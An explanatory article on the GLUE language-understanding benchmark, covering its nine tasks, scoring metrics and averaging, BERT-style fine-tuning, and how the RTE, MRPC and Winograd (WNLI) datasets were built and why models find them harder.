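# The GLUE benchmark, and why its entailment, paraphrase and pronoun tasks are harder for language models

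## The nine GLUE tasks and how a model is scored on them

The General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE, is a set of tests for computer programs that process written English. Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and the company DeepMind released it in 2018. Each of its nine tasks has its own examples and scoring rule, and a website ranks systems by the average of their nine scores. Researchers soon began using GLUE to demonstrate pretrained models, which are neural networks that first learn to predict words in large amounts of unlabelled text. The early ones did well at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They did much worse on RTE, where the model decides whether one short text follows from another, and no better than guessing on WNLI, where it works out what a pronoun refers to. MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two news sentences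 mean the same thing. Its scores look high, partly because of how GLUE computes them.

### What GLUE was for

Most language systems of the time did one job on one kind of text and struggled outside it. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) wanted a measure that favoured models with more general abilities. They collected nine existing datasets because researchers had already accepted them as interesting and difficult, and they deliberately included small ones. A model trained from scratch can learn a good deal from 364,000 pairs of questions but very little from 635 pronoun examples, so it needs to get most of its knowledge for the pronoun task from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues expected the small tasks to eventually make training a separate model from scratch for each task uncompetitive.

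Two similar collections already existed. SentEval tests only programs that turn each sentence separately into a single list of numbers, a vector. This excludes the best systems for translation and entailment, which match the words of the two sentences against each other directly. Bowman, Wang and colleagues pointed to that limit in a workshop talk presenting *GLUE*, and also to the heavy lean toward sentiment among SentEval's ten tasks. The other collection, decaNLP, recasts ten tasks, including summarization, as question answering, a goal they thought more ambitious and less practical than their own. GLUE accepts any system that can take in a sentence or a pair of sentences and return a label or a number.

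### The tasks

The table groups the tasks into the GLUE paper's three families. The sizes come from the dataset card on Hugging Face, a company that hosts a copy of the data.

| Family | Task | What the model decides | Training examples | Test examples | Metric | Text source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | CoLA | Is this a grammatical English sentence? | 8,551 | 1,063 | Matthews correlation | Linguistics books and articles |
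| Single sentence | SST-2 | Is this sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | 1,821 | Accuracy | Film reviews |
| Similarity and paraphrase | MRPC | Do these two sentences mean the same thing? | 3,668 | 1,725 | Accuracy and F1 | Online news |
| Similarity and paraphrase | STS-B | How similar are these two sentences, on a scale up to 5? | 5,749 | 1,379 | Pearson and Spearman correlation | Headlines, captions, entailment data |
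| Similarity and paraphrase | QQP | Do these two questions mean the same thing? | 363,846 | 390,965 | Accuracy and F1 | Quora, a question-and-answer site |
| Inference | MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | 392,702 | 19,643 | Accuracy on two test sets | Ten sources, including speech, fiction and government reports |
| Inference | QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to this question? | 104,743 | 5,463 | Accuracy | Wikipedia |
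| Inference | RTE | Does the second text follow from the first? | 2,490 | 3,000 | Accuracy | News and Wikipedia |
| Inference | WNLI | Does the sentence still follow once a noun replaces its pronoun? | 635 | 146 | Accuracy | Fiction books |

(The GLUE paper gives 7,000 training pairs for STS-B. That is roughly the 5,749 training pairs plus the 1,500 in the development set, the examples that researchers keep aside for tuning.)

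WNLI, RTE and MRPC have the three smallest training sets, so a model could score low on one of them because the task itself is difficult or because there are few examples to learn from.

Several tasks also have test data that differ from their training data. CoLA's test sentences include topics and authors absent from its training set, and half of MNLI's test set comes from five sources that its training set does not cover. QQP's test set has a different mix of labels from its training set.

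QNLI is designed to keep models from relying on word overlap. It pairs each question about a Wikipedia paragraph with every sentence in that paragraph, leaving out pairs with few words in common. The set is balanced so that in half of the pairs, the sentence closest in wording to the question does not answer it. For example, the question "What is the observable effect of W and Z boson exchange?" is paired with a sentence that attributes the weak force to the exchange of those bosons. The correct label is "no" because the sentence does not answer the question, despite the similar wording.

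### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model labels correctly. It means little unless it is compared with a baseline, usually the majority baseline, which is the score a model would get by always giving the most frequent label. RTE's two labels are split roughly evenly, so its majority baseline is about 50%. In WNLI's test set, 65.1% of the pairs are labeled "not entailment", so the majority baseline is 65.1%. A model that scores 65% on both tasks has therefore learned something about entailment but may have learned nothing about pronouns.

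For MRPC and QQP, where the labels are also uneven, GLUE reports F1 beside accuracy. F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the pairs a model marks as paraphrases that really are paraphrases, and recall is the share of the real paraphrases that it marks. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 measures precision and recall on the positive label only. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so marking every pair as a paraphrase gives a precision of 0.68, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.81. In QQP, 63% of the pairs are non-matches, and a model that always gives that label has an F1 of zero. An MRPC score in the low eighties is therefore close to the always-paraphrase baseline if it is an F1, but well above that baseline's 68% if it is an accuracy. Published results do not always give both. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced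 Google's influential pretrained model of that name, reported only F1 for MRPC, with 89.3 for the larger version.

CoLA uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes into account true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

CoLA is scored by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Uninformed guessing scores 0 however unbalanced the labels are. GLUE multiplies the coefficient by 100, like every other score, so it is easy to mistake for a percentage. The larger BERT scores 60.5 on CoLA and 94.9 on SST-2. The SST-2 score is the percentage of correct answers, but the CoLA score doesn't mean that the model gets four in ten grammar judgements wrong.

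Suppose a test has 100 sentences, 70 of them grammatical, and a model labels 65 of the 70 and 19 of the other 30 correctly. Its accuracy is 84%, but its Matthews correlation is (65 × 19 − 11 × 5) / √(76 × 70 × 30 × 24), or 0.60. A model that calls every sentence grammatical has an accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0 on the same test. Grammar may still be harder for BERT than sentiment, but the gap in accuracy is much smaller than 34 points.

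STS-B has scores instead of labels, and GLUE uses two correlations to evaluate models on it. Pearson correlation measures how closely a model's scores follow the human scores along a straight line. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it depends only on whether the model puts the pairs in the right order. A model that puts all the pairs in the right order but squeezes nearly all its scores toward the middle of the scale gets a perfect Spearman correlation and a lower Pearson correlation.

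### The average

GLUE's overall score is a macro-average, meaning that every task counts equally. Where a task has two metrics, the site averages those first. The best baseline system in the GLUE paper, a recurrent network trained on all nine tasks together, works as an example:

| Task | Reported scores | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| MRPC | 78.0 / 84.4 | 81.2 |
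| STS-B | 74.2 / 72.3 | 73.25 |
| QQP | 84.3 / 63.1 | 73.7 |
| MNLI | 74.1 / 74.5 | 74.3 |
| QNLI | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| RTE | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 |

The nine task scores add up to 630.25, for an average of 70.0. Adding them treats a Matthews correlation, several accuracies and an average of accuracy and F1 as if they measured the same thing.

Equal weighting also means that WNLI's 146 test pairs count as much as QQP's 391,000. A model that gets 44 more WNLI pairs right gains 30 points on that task and 3.3 points overall. Gaining 30 points of accuracy on QQP would take about 117,000 more right answers. A system that always gives WNLI's most frequent label, the majority baseline, gets 7.2 points of its overall score from that task.

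Devlin and colleagues called WNLI problematic and left it out of their own average. They reported 82.1 for the larger BERT, which is the average only if MNLI's two test sets count as two tasks. The official GLUE score for the same model was 80.5. Because of choices like these, averages from different papers often can't be compared to within a point or two.

### How a BERT-style model learns a task

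Most later entrants used some form of BERT's method. In pretraining, the network processes 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The training program hides a random 15% of the word pieces, and the network learns to predict them. It also learns to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source text. None of this requires human labels.

The next step is fine-tuning, which trains the pretrained model further on the labelled examples of one task. For a pair of sentences, this works as follows.

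1. The program joins the two sentences into one sequence. A special classification token, CLS for short, stands at the front, and a separator token marks the boundary. Each word piece also carries a code for its position and for the sentence it belongs to.
2. The sequence passes through the network's layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. At every layer each word piece can draw on all the others, including those in the other sentence. GLUE's simplest baselines, by contrast, encode the two sentences separately and compare only the finished vectors.
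3. The last layer produces a vector for the CLS token, 768 numbers long in the smaller model. A new classification layer multiplies this vector by a table of weights and turns the result into one probability per label. For two labels, as McCormick and Ryan, in *GLUE Explained*, set out, the table measures 2 by 768. That makes 1,536 new numbers on top of about 110 million pretrained ones.
4. The training program compares the probabilities with the correct label. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The program then changes every weight in the network slightly to reduce it, the pretrained weights included.

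Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in batches of 32 examples, going through each training set three times. This gives about 36,800 updates on MNLI, 234 on RTE and 60 on WNLI. Training the larger model was sometimes unstable on the small datasets, so they ran it several times with different random settings and kept the run that did best on the development set.

Each task gets its own copy of the network. The nine copies have only their pretraining in common, so the sharing of knowledge across tasks that GLUE was meant to encourage happens during pretraining. The GLUE paper's own baselines instead shared knowledge by training one network on all nine tasks at once.

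### Which test labels were secret

Entrants download the test sentences without labels, run their model, and upload its predictions to the GLUE site for scoring. The site limits them to two submissions a day to keep them from tuning their systems to the hidden answers. Hugging Face's copy of the data has −1 in place of every test label because the labels are not public, as explained in the discussion thread *Incorrect test set labels for RTE and CoLA datasets via load_dataset*.

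Hiding the test labels protects some tasks better than others. The labels for CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI had never been public, and GLUE obtained them privately from the people who made the datasets. WNLI's test pairs are based on new examples from the creators of the original pronoun test. The other five tasks, including RTE and MRPC, reuse test data whose labels were already public, so an entrant could look them up in the original datasets.

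### The diagnostic set

GLUE also comes with a diagnostic set of about 1,100 entailment examples, which do not count toward the score but are meant to show what kinds of sentence a model gets wrong. Its creators started from a list of linguistic phenomena, looked for real sentences in news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers, and edited each one into a pair that tested a single phenomenon. They kept the edits small so that the two sentences would share most of their words. They labelled every pair twice, once with each sentence as the premise, which turned 550 pairs into 1,100 examples (1,104 in the distributed file).

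A pair of sentences often gets different entailment labels in each direction. "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying". The reverse does not hold, since a person who has seen only flying hummingbirds can truthfully say the second sentence but not the first.

There are 33 phenomena in four broad categories, and one example may belong to several:

- lexical semantics, or the meanings of single words, such as "agree" against "disagree" (368 examples);
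- predicate-argument structure, or who did what to whom, which includes pronoun reference and active against passive voice (424);
- logic, including negation, conditionals and words like "all" and "some" (364);
- knowledge of the world and common sense (284).

A short version of the GLUE paper, also by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), gives an example of the knowledge category. Its two sentences about Elon Musk are identical except that one says "car" where the other says "Tesla roadster", so a model has to know that a Tesla roadster is a kind of car.

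Two simple classifiers, trained on large entailment datasets using only the second sentence of each pair, scored 32.7% and 36.4% on the diagnostic examples. This is close to chance for three labels, so the second sentence alone does not give away the answer. Six language researchers labelled a sample of 50 pairs with high agreement (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect).

A system labels the diagnostic set with its MNLI classifier, and its predictions are scored with a three-label version of the Matthews correlation. Wang and colleagues advised against comparing scores across categories, because the mix of examples in each is arbitrary, but it is fair to compare two models on the same category.

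### SuperGLUE

By early July 2019, the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the estimated 87.1 for people without special training. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) replaced it with *SuperGLUE*, a harder set of eight tasks. They again weighted the tasks equally, saying they had no fair alternative. To find tasks, they put out a public call and received about 30 proposals. They tested both a BERT model and crowdworkers on the suitable ones, and rejected tasks that BERT already did well or that people could not do without long training.

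SuperGLUE kept GLUE's diagnostic set and two of its tasks, RTE and the Winograd pronoun task (WNLI), which the SuperGLUE paper describes as GLUE's two hardest. Models had recently improved a great deal on both but still trailed people by nearly eight points on RTE and about six on WNLI. RTE kept its format, although the paper lists 300 test examples for it where GLUE has 3,000. The pronoun task now gives the model one sentence with a pronoun and a noun marked in it, and the model decides whether the pronoun refers to the noun.

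SuperGLUE dropped MRPC and six other GLUE tasks, and did not add a new paraphrase task. Its designers tried PAWS, a newer paraphrase dataset whose sentence pairs share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing. They left it out because BERT reached 91.9% accuracy on its Wikipedia portion, above the crowdworkers' 84%.

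## How the RTE, MRPC and Winograd examples were made and what they ask of a reader

The sentences in RTE, MRPC and WNLI come from three projects older than GLUE. For RTE, annotators collected pairs of texts by hand to imitate the correct and incorrect output of search engines, translation programs and similar tools. For MRPC, a program picked out pairs of similar sentences from news articles, and people judged whether they meant the same thing. Researchers wrote most of the Winograd sentences, aiming for puzzles that a program could not solve with word statistics. How the examples were made largely determines what a reader has to do to label them correctly.

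### RTE: what a typical reader would infer

RTE stands for Recognising Textual Entailment, a series of competitions for language programs that began in 2005 under PASCAL, a European research network. The organizers of the first competition, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), explain in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* that they wanted one task on which methods from different fields could compete. Programs for search, question answering, summarization and translation all have to cope with the many ways people can word the same fact. For example, a news report about the recovery of "The Scream" by Edvard Munch answers the question of who painted it, but a program has to work out that the report implies "Edvard Munch painted The Scream". Each field had its own methods for doing this and judged them by how well the finished application worked, which made the methods hard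 to compare.

Each example has a text, T, and a hypothesis, H, which is often shorter. (Later work, including GLUE, calls T the premise.) By the challenge's definition, T entails H when a typical person who reads T "would infer that H is most likely true". The words "most likely" make this looser than the usual definition in formal semantics, which requires H to be true in every possible circumstance where T is true. For example, one T mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and its H says that the cardinal died in 1993. He could have been wounded in the shootout and died the next year, but the annotators still marked H as true because the context suggests that he died in 1993.

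PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) contain an earlier version of the definition, which required that people be able to infer the meaning of H from the meaning of T, with no reference to likelihood. The 2006 wording lasted, and it appears again in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*.

The annotators of the first RTE challenge worked through seven applications and looked for pairs that a real system might get right or wrong. Some examples in the table are shortened or reworded.

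| Application | How annotators made the pairs | Text | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information retrieval | Used a news sentence as a search query and chose among the documents found | Google files for its long awaited IPO | Google goes public | True |
| Comparable documents | Matched sentences with shared words from reports of the same story | Jakarta's site had its first settlements at a river mouth, perhaps by the 5th century | Jakarta's site had its first settlements as early as the 5th century | True |
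| Reading comprehension | Wrote a claim about a news story, as in a test for high school students | Time Warner is the largest media and internet company in the world | Time Warner is the largest company in the world | False |
| Question answering | Turned a question and its supposed answer into a statement | Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon, visited Prague | Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister | True |
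| Information extraction | Stated a relation, such as a killing, that a news sentence seemed to report | Guerrillas killed a peasant in the city of Flores | Guerrillas killed a civilian | True |
| Machine translation | Compared an automatic translation with a human one | The economy added 228,000 jobs after a disappointing 112,000 in June | The economy added 228,000 jobs after disappointing the 112,000 of June | False |
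| Paraphrase acquisition | Applied a rewriting rule that a program had learned | The girl was found in Drummondville | Drummondville contains the girl | False |

A reader needs quite different skills for these pairs. The Flores example requires knowing that a peasant is normally a civilian, and the Time Warner example requires noticing that a dropped phrase changes the claim. In the jobs example, nearly every word is the same, but "disappointing" has changed from an adjective into a verb.

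Half of the pairs are labeled true and half false. The annotators limited the number of very difficult pairs and tried to prevent word overlap from giving away the answer. They overcorrected slightly, so among pairs with very high overlap, more were false than true, which affected the design or results of several competing systems. The organizers also discarded about a third of the original pairs, either because a second annotator disagreed with the label or because the pair looked controversial.

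In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues illustrate RTE with a pair that is a difficult case for the definition. In the premise, the Christopher Reeve Foundation reports that lung cancer has killed Dana Reeve, aged 44, whose late husband was the actor Christopher Reeve. The hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident."

The hypothesis is true, since Christopher Reeve was paralysed in a famous fall from a horse in 1995. But the label is "not entailment" because the premise doesn't imply an accident. From the premise, a reader can infer that he was an actor, that Dana was his wife, that he died before her and that a foundation has his name.

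Taken literally, the definition could give the opposite label, because a typical person who reads the premise and remembers the accident would say that the hypothesis is most likely true. The annotation guidelines for the first challenge address this. They require the hypothesis to follow from the text, and they let annotators assume only common background knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO, and not highly specific facts, such as the price Yahoo paid for Overture. The Reeve pair must come from a later challenge, because Dana Reeve died in 2006, but its label fits these rules.

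The line between the two kinds of knowledge is not always clear. Another text describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent state, and the annotators accepted the hypothesis that its national language is Arabic. A reader therefore has to use general knowledge about Arab countries in one example and ignore a well-known fact about an actor in another. This could be a particular problem for a pretrained model. If its pretraining data often mentions Reeve's accident, the model may treat the hypothesis as probable whatever the text contains. In other examples, a model could ignore the text and still choose the right label. One text describes a ceremony in Washington to commemorate the Normandy landings, and the hypothesis places Washington in Normandy, which a model could reject from geography alone.

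GLUE's version of RTE combines data from the first, second, third and fifth challenges. Wang and colleagues left out the fourth because its data was not publicly available, and the sixth and seventh because the task had changed. The main task of the seventh, for example, was to recognize entailment within a whole corpus.

Some of the challenges had three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Wang and colleagues merged contradiction and neutral into "not entailment" so that all the data would have the same two labels. With three labels, the hypothesis about Christopher Reeve's accident would be neutral, while a hypothesis that Dana Reeve was still alive would be a contradiction. In GLUE both are "not entailment". A model trained only on RTE therefore gets no information about whether a hypothesis conflicts with the premise or merely goes beyond it. MNLI, the large entailment task,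 keeps the three labels.

### MRPC: how much difference the judges allowed

Bill Dolan of Microsoft Research, who co-wrote *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007), had already worked on the related problem of paraphrase. Researchers had little data for training programs to recognize or produce paraphrases, because people do not normally write the same text twice in different words. However, many news agencies report the same events. *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases* (Dolan and Brockett, 2005) describes how this overlap was used to build the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, or MRPC.

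1. They started from 32,408 clusters of news articles, each on one story, which they had collected from the web over two years. A program extracted about 13 million pairs of sentences from the clusters. It accepted a pair if one sentence could become the other with at most 20 word changes and the two had similar lengths. It also accepted pairs in which both sentences came from the first three of their articles. In earlier work, Dolan, Quirk and Brockett (2004), in *Unsupervised Construction of Large Paraphrase Corpora*, had paired opening sentences because they presumably summarize the story.
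2. The program kept only articles whose author and copyright holder it could identify, and applied stricter filters. Each sentence had to have between 5 and 40 words, and the shorter one had to be at least two thirds as long as the longer. The pair had to share at least three words but also differ by at least eight. This left 49,375 pairs.
3. Dolan and Brockett trained a classifier on 10,000 other pairs that two people had labelled by hand. It used features such as shared words, edit distance and lists of synonyms. They deliberately set it to accept too many pairs, because they wanted plausible near-misses as well as paraphrases. It accepted 20,574.
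4. They picked 5,801 of these at random. Two judges decided whether each pair was "semantically equivalent", and a third settled disagreements. The judges accepted 3,900 pairs, or 67%.

A pair had to look like a paraphrase to pass the filters, so even the pairs judged not to be paraphrases tend to share many words. Average word overlap in the corpus is about 0.7. The filters also exclude pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in entirely different words.

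Two pairs from the MRPC training set on Hugging Face show how little word overlap can reveal about whether two sentences are paraphrases. In the first pair, one sentence says that Amrozi accused his brother, "whom he called 'the witness'", of deliberately distorting his evidence. The other begins "Referring to him as only 'the witness'" and then reports the same accusation. Both sentences state the same facts, and the pair is labeled "equivalent".

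The second pair is labeled "not equivalent". Both sentences report that the House approved a bill in March making it harder for consumers to erase their debts in bankruptcy. One calls the approval "overwhelming", and the other calls it "speedy" and adds that the White House had endorsed the bill.

Dolan and Brockett measured the difference between two sentences by counting the distinct words that appear in only one of them. The count below ignores punctuation and capitalization.

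| | Amrozi pair | Bankruptcy pair |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words in the first sentence | 13 | 18 |
| Distinct words in the second sentence | 15 | 24 |
| Words in both | 10 | 17 |
| Words in only one | 8 | 8 |
| Share of the first sentence's words that the second repeats | 77% | 94% |
| Label | Equivalent | Not equivalent |

The sentences in each pair differ by exactly eight words, the smallest difference the filter allows. By the last measure, the pair with different meanings overlaps more. To label both pairs correctly, a reader has to match the facts in the two sentences, find any that appear in only one, and decide whether they matter.

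The last of these steps is difficult because the judges had no firm rule for it. Dolan and Brockett told them to use their best judgement about whether two sentences, at a high level, "mean the same thing". If a full paraphrase requires each sentence to entail the other, most of the "equivalent" pairs are not full paraphrases. In one pair, both sentences report that Charles O. Prince will succeed a Mr. Weill, but only one describes Prince as Weill's "longtime confidant". By the standards of RTE, the longer sentence entails the shorter one, but not the reverse. Dolan and Brockett accepted such pairs because requiring entailment in both directions would have left almost nothing but pairs with nearly identical wording.

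They give four sentences about scientists decoding the genome of the pathogen that causes Sudden Oak Death, a tree disease, and say that any two would have counted as paraphrases. In one sentence the work is credited to US scientists, and in another to the Joint Genome Institute. A third includes the detail that the disease has killed tens of thousands of trees in California.

The judges tolerated more extra detail in some pairs than in others. In one training pair, labeled "equivalent", both sentences say that revenue fell 15 percent in the first quarter, and one adds that a scandal was hanging over "Stewart's company". In another, labeled "not equivalent", both say that a typical household paying $840 a year could save about $30, and one adds that a commission still has to work out the details of the plan. The unfinished plan makes the saving less certain, which may justify the different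 label, but other judges could easily have chosen the opposite labels.

Dolan and Brockett tried to make the paraphrase decision more concrete by adding a checkbox for cases where one sentence fully entails the other, but the judges became frustrated, worked more slowly and agreed less often. Most attempts to list the kinds of grammatical difference that should not count had a similar result. Dolan and Brockett concluded that each pair is so particular that common sense has to come before formal guidelines.

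One of the few firm rules was that judges had to treat a pronoun or other short reference as equivalent to its full form, however different they looked. In one "equivalent" pair, Secretary of State Colin Powell "brushed off this possibility" in one sentence and "ruled out a non-aggression treaty" in the other. A reader can't tell from the first sentence alone what the possibility is. Annotators in the first RTE challenge instead replaced such references with the full name, so that each text would make sense alone.

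The judges also saw slightly different sentences from the ones in the released data, because Dolan and Brockett replaced some details, such as days and sums of money, with general placeholders during the judging and restored them afterwards. This probably explains some odd labels. In one training pair, Hartford's shares rise $2.88 to $46.50 in one sentence and $2.28 to $45.90 in the other, and the label is "equivalent". With the amounts hidden, the sentences would look much the same. A model that answered "not equivalent" because the amounts differ would be marked wrong.

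GLUE uses nearly two thirds of MRPC for training. Dolan and Brockett thought its small size and the bias from the selection method might make it unsuitable for this, and expected it to be useful mainly for evaluation.

### Winograd schemas: one word that changes the answer

The Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) grew partly out of dissatisfaction with RTE. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed it as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2012 paper by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, made the proposal widely known. They liked that RTE had a simple yes-or-no format and that a machine could not dodge its questions, but they thought its idea of entailment was unclear. For example, the recovered painting of "The Scream" was very likely worth more than $1,000, but the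 report of its recovery does not strictly entail this. They also thought many RTE questions were too easy to test intelligence. In one from 2010, the text describes a series of explosions that killed at least 35 people, and the hypothesis is that at least 30 people died.

A Winograd schema is a question about a pronoun. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains a sentence about city councilmen who refused demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Nothing else in the sentence changes, so the reader must be using knowledge about councils, demonstrations and permits.

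Levesque's best-known schema has the same structure: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to say which object is too big, and the answer is the trophy. With "small" in place of "big", the answer is the suitcase. A valid schema has to meet these conditions:

- The sentence mentions two parties of the same general kind, such as two men, two women or two objects.
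- A pronoun refers to one of them but would also be grammatically suitable for the other. "It" can stand for a trophy or a suitcase.
- The question is which of the two the pronoun refers to.
- A special word, here "big", has an alternate, here "small", that leaves the sentence natural but reverses the answer.

The special word is there to defeat shortcuts. A program that always chooses the noun nearer to the pronoun answers "the suitcase" for both versions, which is right for "small" and wrong for "big". A program that relies on any other clue that stays the same in both versions will also get one right and one wrong. The test uses one randomly chosen version of each schema, so such a program has an expected accuracy of 50%.

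The special word can still give away the answer, and Levesque and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. One is that the word fits only one of the candidates. In a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they were pregnant", only the women can be pregnant, and if the word is "carcinogenic", only the pills fit. A program can ignore the rest of the sentence. The other is that the word is strongly associated with one candidate. If a racecar passes a school bus because "it was going so fast", a program could choose the racecar because that word often appears near "fast". Levesque and colleagues suggest replacing the racecar with a delivery truck.

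A schema can also fail because the answer is not obvious enough. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", "he" is clearly Bill, but if "jealous" becomes "pleased", "he" could be either man. Levesque and colleagues wanted questions that an untrained adult ("your Aunt Edna") could answer immediately.

These conditions were hard to apply. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues admit that the challenge's creators had expected to write schemas quickly and in large numbers. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed about three an hour. Common sense cannot override some English pronoun rules. If a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because the trophy has an awkward shape "and it is too small", the reader takes "it" to be the trophy, even though this makes no sense. It is also hard to say when a word association is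 strong enough to disqualify a schema, since that depends on which texts one counts.

Some unsuitable schemas got into the collection. An earlier survey, *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020), reports that word association points to the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People often talk about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees.

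The better schemas draw on many kinds of knowledge. To know whether a sack of potatoes or a bag of flour had to be moved first, the reader has to work out which was on top. In another schema, a man paid for Charlie's college education, and Charlie now acts as though he has forgotten. To tell which of them "he" refers to when "he" is described as hurt or ungrateful, the reader needs to know what people feel they owe each other. Kocijan and colleagues add in their 2022 history that this schema may not work so well in countries where college is nearly free.

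### From a schema to WNLI rows

To fit the pronoun questions to GLUE's sentence-pair format, Wang and colleagues converted them into entailment. The trophy schema, in the wording that WNLI uses, goes through these steps:

1. Take one version of the sentence: "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large."
2. Find the pronoun, "it", and the nouns that it could refer to, the trophy and the suitcase.
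3. Copy the part of the sentence that contains the pronoun, and make one hypothesis for each noun by putting the noun in the pronoun's place.
4. Pair each hypothesis with the original sentence as the premise. The pair with the correct noun gets the label "entailment", and the other gets "not entailment".
5. Do the same with "small".

The result is four rows:

| Last word of the premise | Hypothesis | Label |
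|---|---|---|
| large | The trophy is too large. | Entailment |
| large | The suitcase is too large. | Not entailment |
| small | The suitcase is too small. | Entailment |
| small | The trophy is too small. | Not entailment |

Both "not entailment" rows are in the WNLI training set on Hugging Face. In longer examples the hypothesis may repeat the whole sentence, and a few contain mistakes. One about politicians who make rules to regulate settlers reads "They must make rules to regular the politicians."

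In the Winograd examples, "entailment" has a narrow meaning. For the premise "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry.", the hypothesis "The worm was hungry" is labeled "not entailment". The worm might have been hungry too, but the label means only that "it" does not refer to the worm.

The conversion also changes the task from choosing between two answers to accepting or rejecting one at a time. A model could correctly rate the trophy a better fit than the suitcase but still accept both hypotheses, getting one row right and one wrong. Wang and colleagues warned that a WNLI score therefore does not correspond systematically to a score on the original test. Researchers later had more success after turning the rows back into pronoun questions.

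WNLI is very small. Wang and colleagues report 634 training pairs, and the 2020 review by Kocijan and colleagues reports 634 training, 70 development and 145 test examples. The distributed files have one more in each split, with 635, 71 and 146. The training rows are numbered 0 to 634, so someone may have taken the last number as the total. Some of the examples have no special word and no twin, so the guarantee against shortcuts does not cover them.

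The development set has a more serious defect. Each premise produces at least two rows, and only one of them can have the label "entailment". In WNLI, many rows from the same premise ended up on different sides of the split. For example, the training set might contain the trophy premise with "The suitcase is too large" (not entailment), and the development set the same premise with "The trophy is too large" (entailment). A model that has learned to connect this premise with "not entailment" will get the development row wrong. (The SuperGLUE paper describes the shared sentences as premises, while the GLUE paper describes them as hypotheses. Either way, the label flips.)

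Memorizing the training set can therefore push a model's accuracy below chance, and memorizing is easy with so few examples. Suppose that half of the development rows share a premise with a training row that has the opposite label. A model that has memorized the training set and guesses on everything else would get that half wrong and about half of the rest right, for an accuracy of about 25%. The development score is then a poor guide for choosing between versions of a model, since a version that has learned more from the training set may score lower. SuperGLUE's version of the task avoids this by not sharing sentences between the training, development and test sets.

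The training labels are about evenly balanced, but 95 of the 146 test rows are "not entailment", which gives the majority baseline of 65%. The other 51 rows have the correct noun. If each premise contributed one correct row and one row for every wrong candidate, each pronoun had nearly three candidates on average. The test sentences come from fiction, where a passage may easily mention three people. A model that learned from the training set to predict "entailment" half of the time would accept too many candidates on the test.

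### Sentiment and similarity by comparison

In SST-2, the sentiment task, a single word is often enough to classify a sentence. A critic who calls a film "dazzling" probably liked it, and one who calls it "tedious" probably did not. Sometimes the model has to combine the word with the rest of the sentence, as in "never as dazzling as it wants to be". But a model that learns which words go with praise and which with complaint will be right much of the time, and it has a large training set to learn them from. The trophy schema has no word that gives away the answer like this, and a reader can tell that "large" refers to the trophy only by knowing how things fit into suitcases.

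STS-B, the graded similarity task, uses pairs of sentences, like RTE and MRPC, but a model can do fairly well from an overall impression of how similar they are. People gave 3.6 out of 5 to a pair of sentences about a man playing a guitar and a man singing and playing a guitar, and 2.6 to a pair about a man riding a horse and a girl riding a horse. A pair about a man fishing and a man exercising got only 0.5, although the two sentences share most of their words, so counting shared words is not enough. The model has to know roughly how similar the activities are, but it does not have to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, and a small error lowers its score only slightly. A model that gives the guitar sentences 3.2 instead of 3.6 has done well. In MRPC, a model that finds the two bankruptcy sentences very similar still has to decide whether they count as paraphrases, and it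 gets no partial credit for a wrong answer.

These comparisons suggest that RTE and WNLI may be harder for models because the answer depends on reasoning and on knowledge that the sentences do not state. Wang and colleagues' results on the GLUE diagnostic set are consistent with this, since their baseline models did well when individual words gave strong clues but poorly when the answer depended on deeper logical structure.

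RTE and WNLI may also be hard because they have very few training examples, and WNLI has an awkward format and a misleading development set. Some researchers doubted from the start that pronoun puzzles would require understanding. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the puzzles without addressing the problem of understanding.

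If missing knowledge is the main problem, extra labelled examples should help only as far as they supply that knowledge, and changing the form of the question should make little difference. If the format is to blame, a model with the same pretraining should do much better when the question takes another form. In either case, people should find RTE and the Winograd task easy. But even careful readers should often disagree with MRPC's labels, because those labels depend on a cut-off that the judges could not put into words.

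## Model scores compared with human scores

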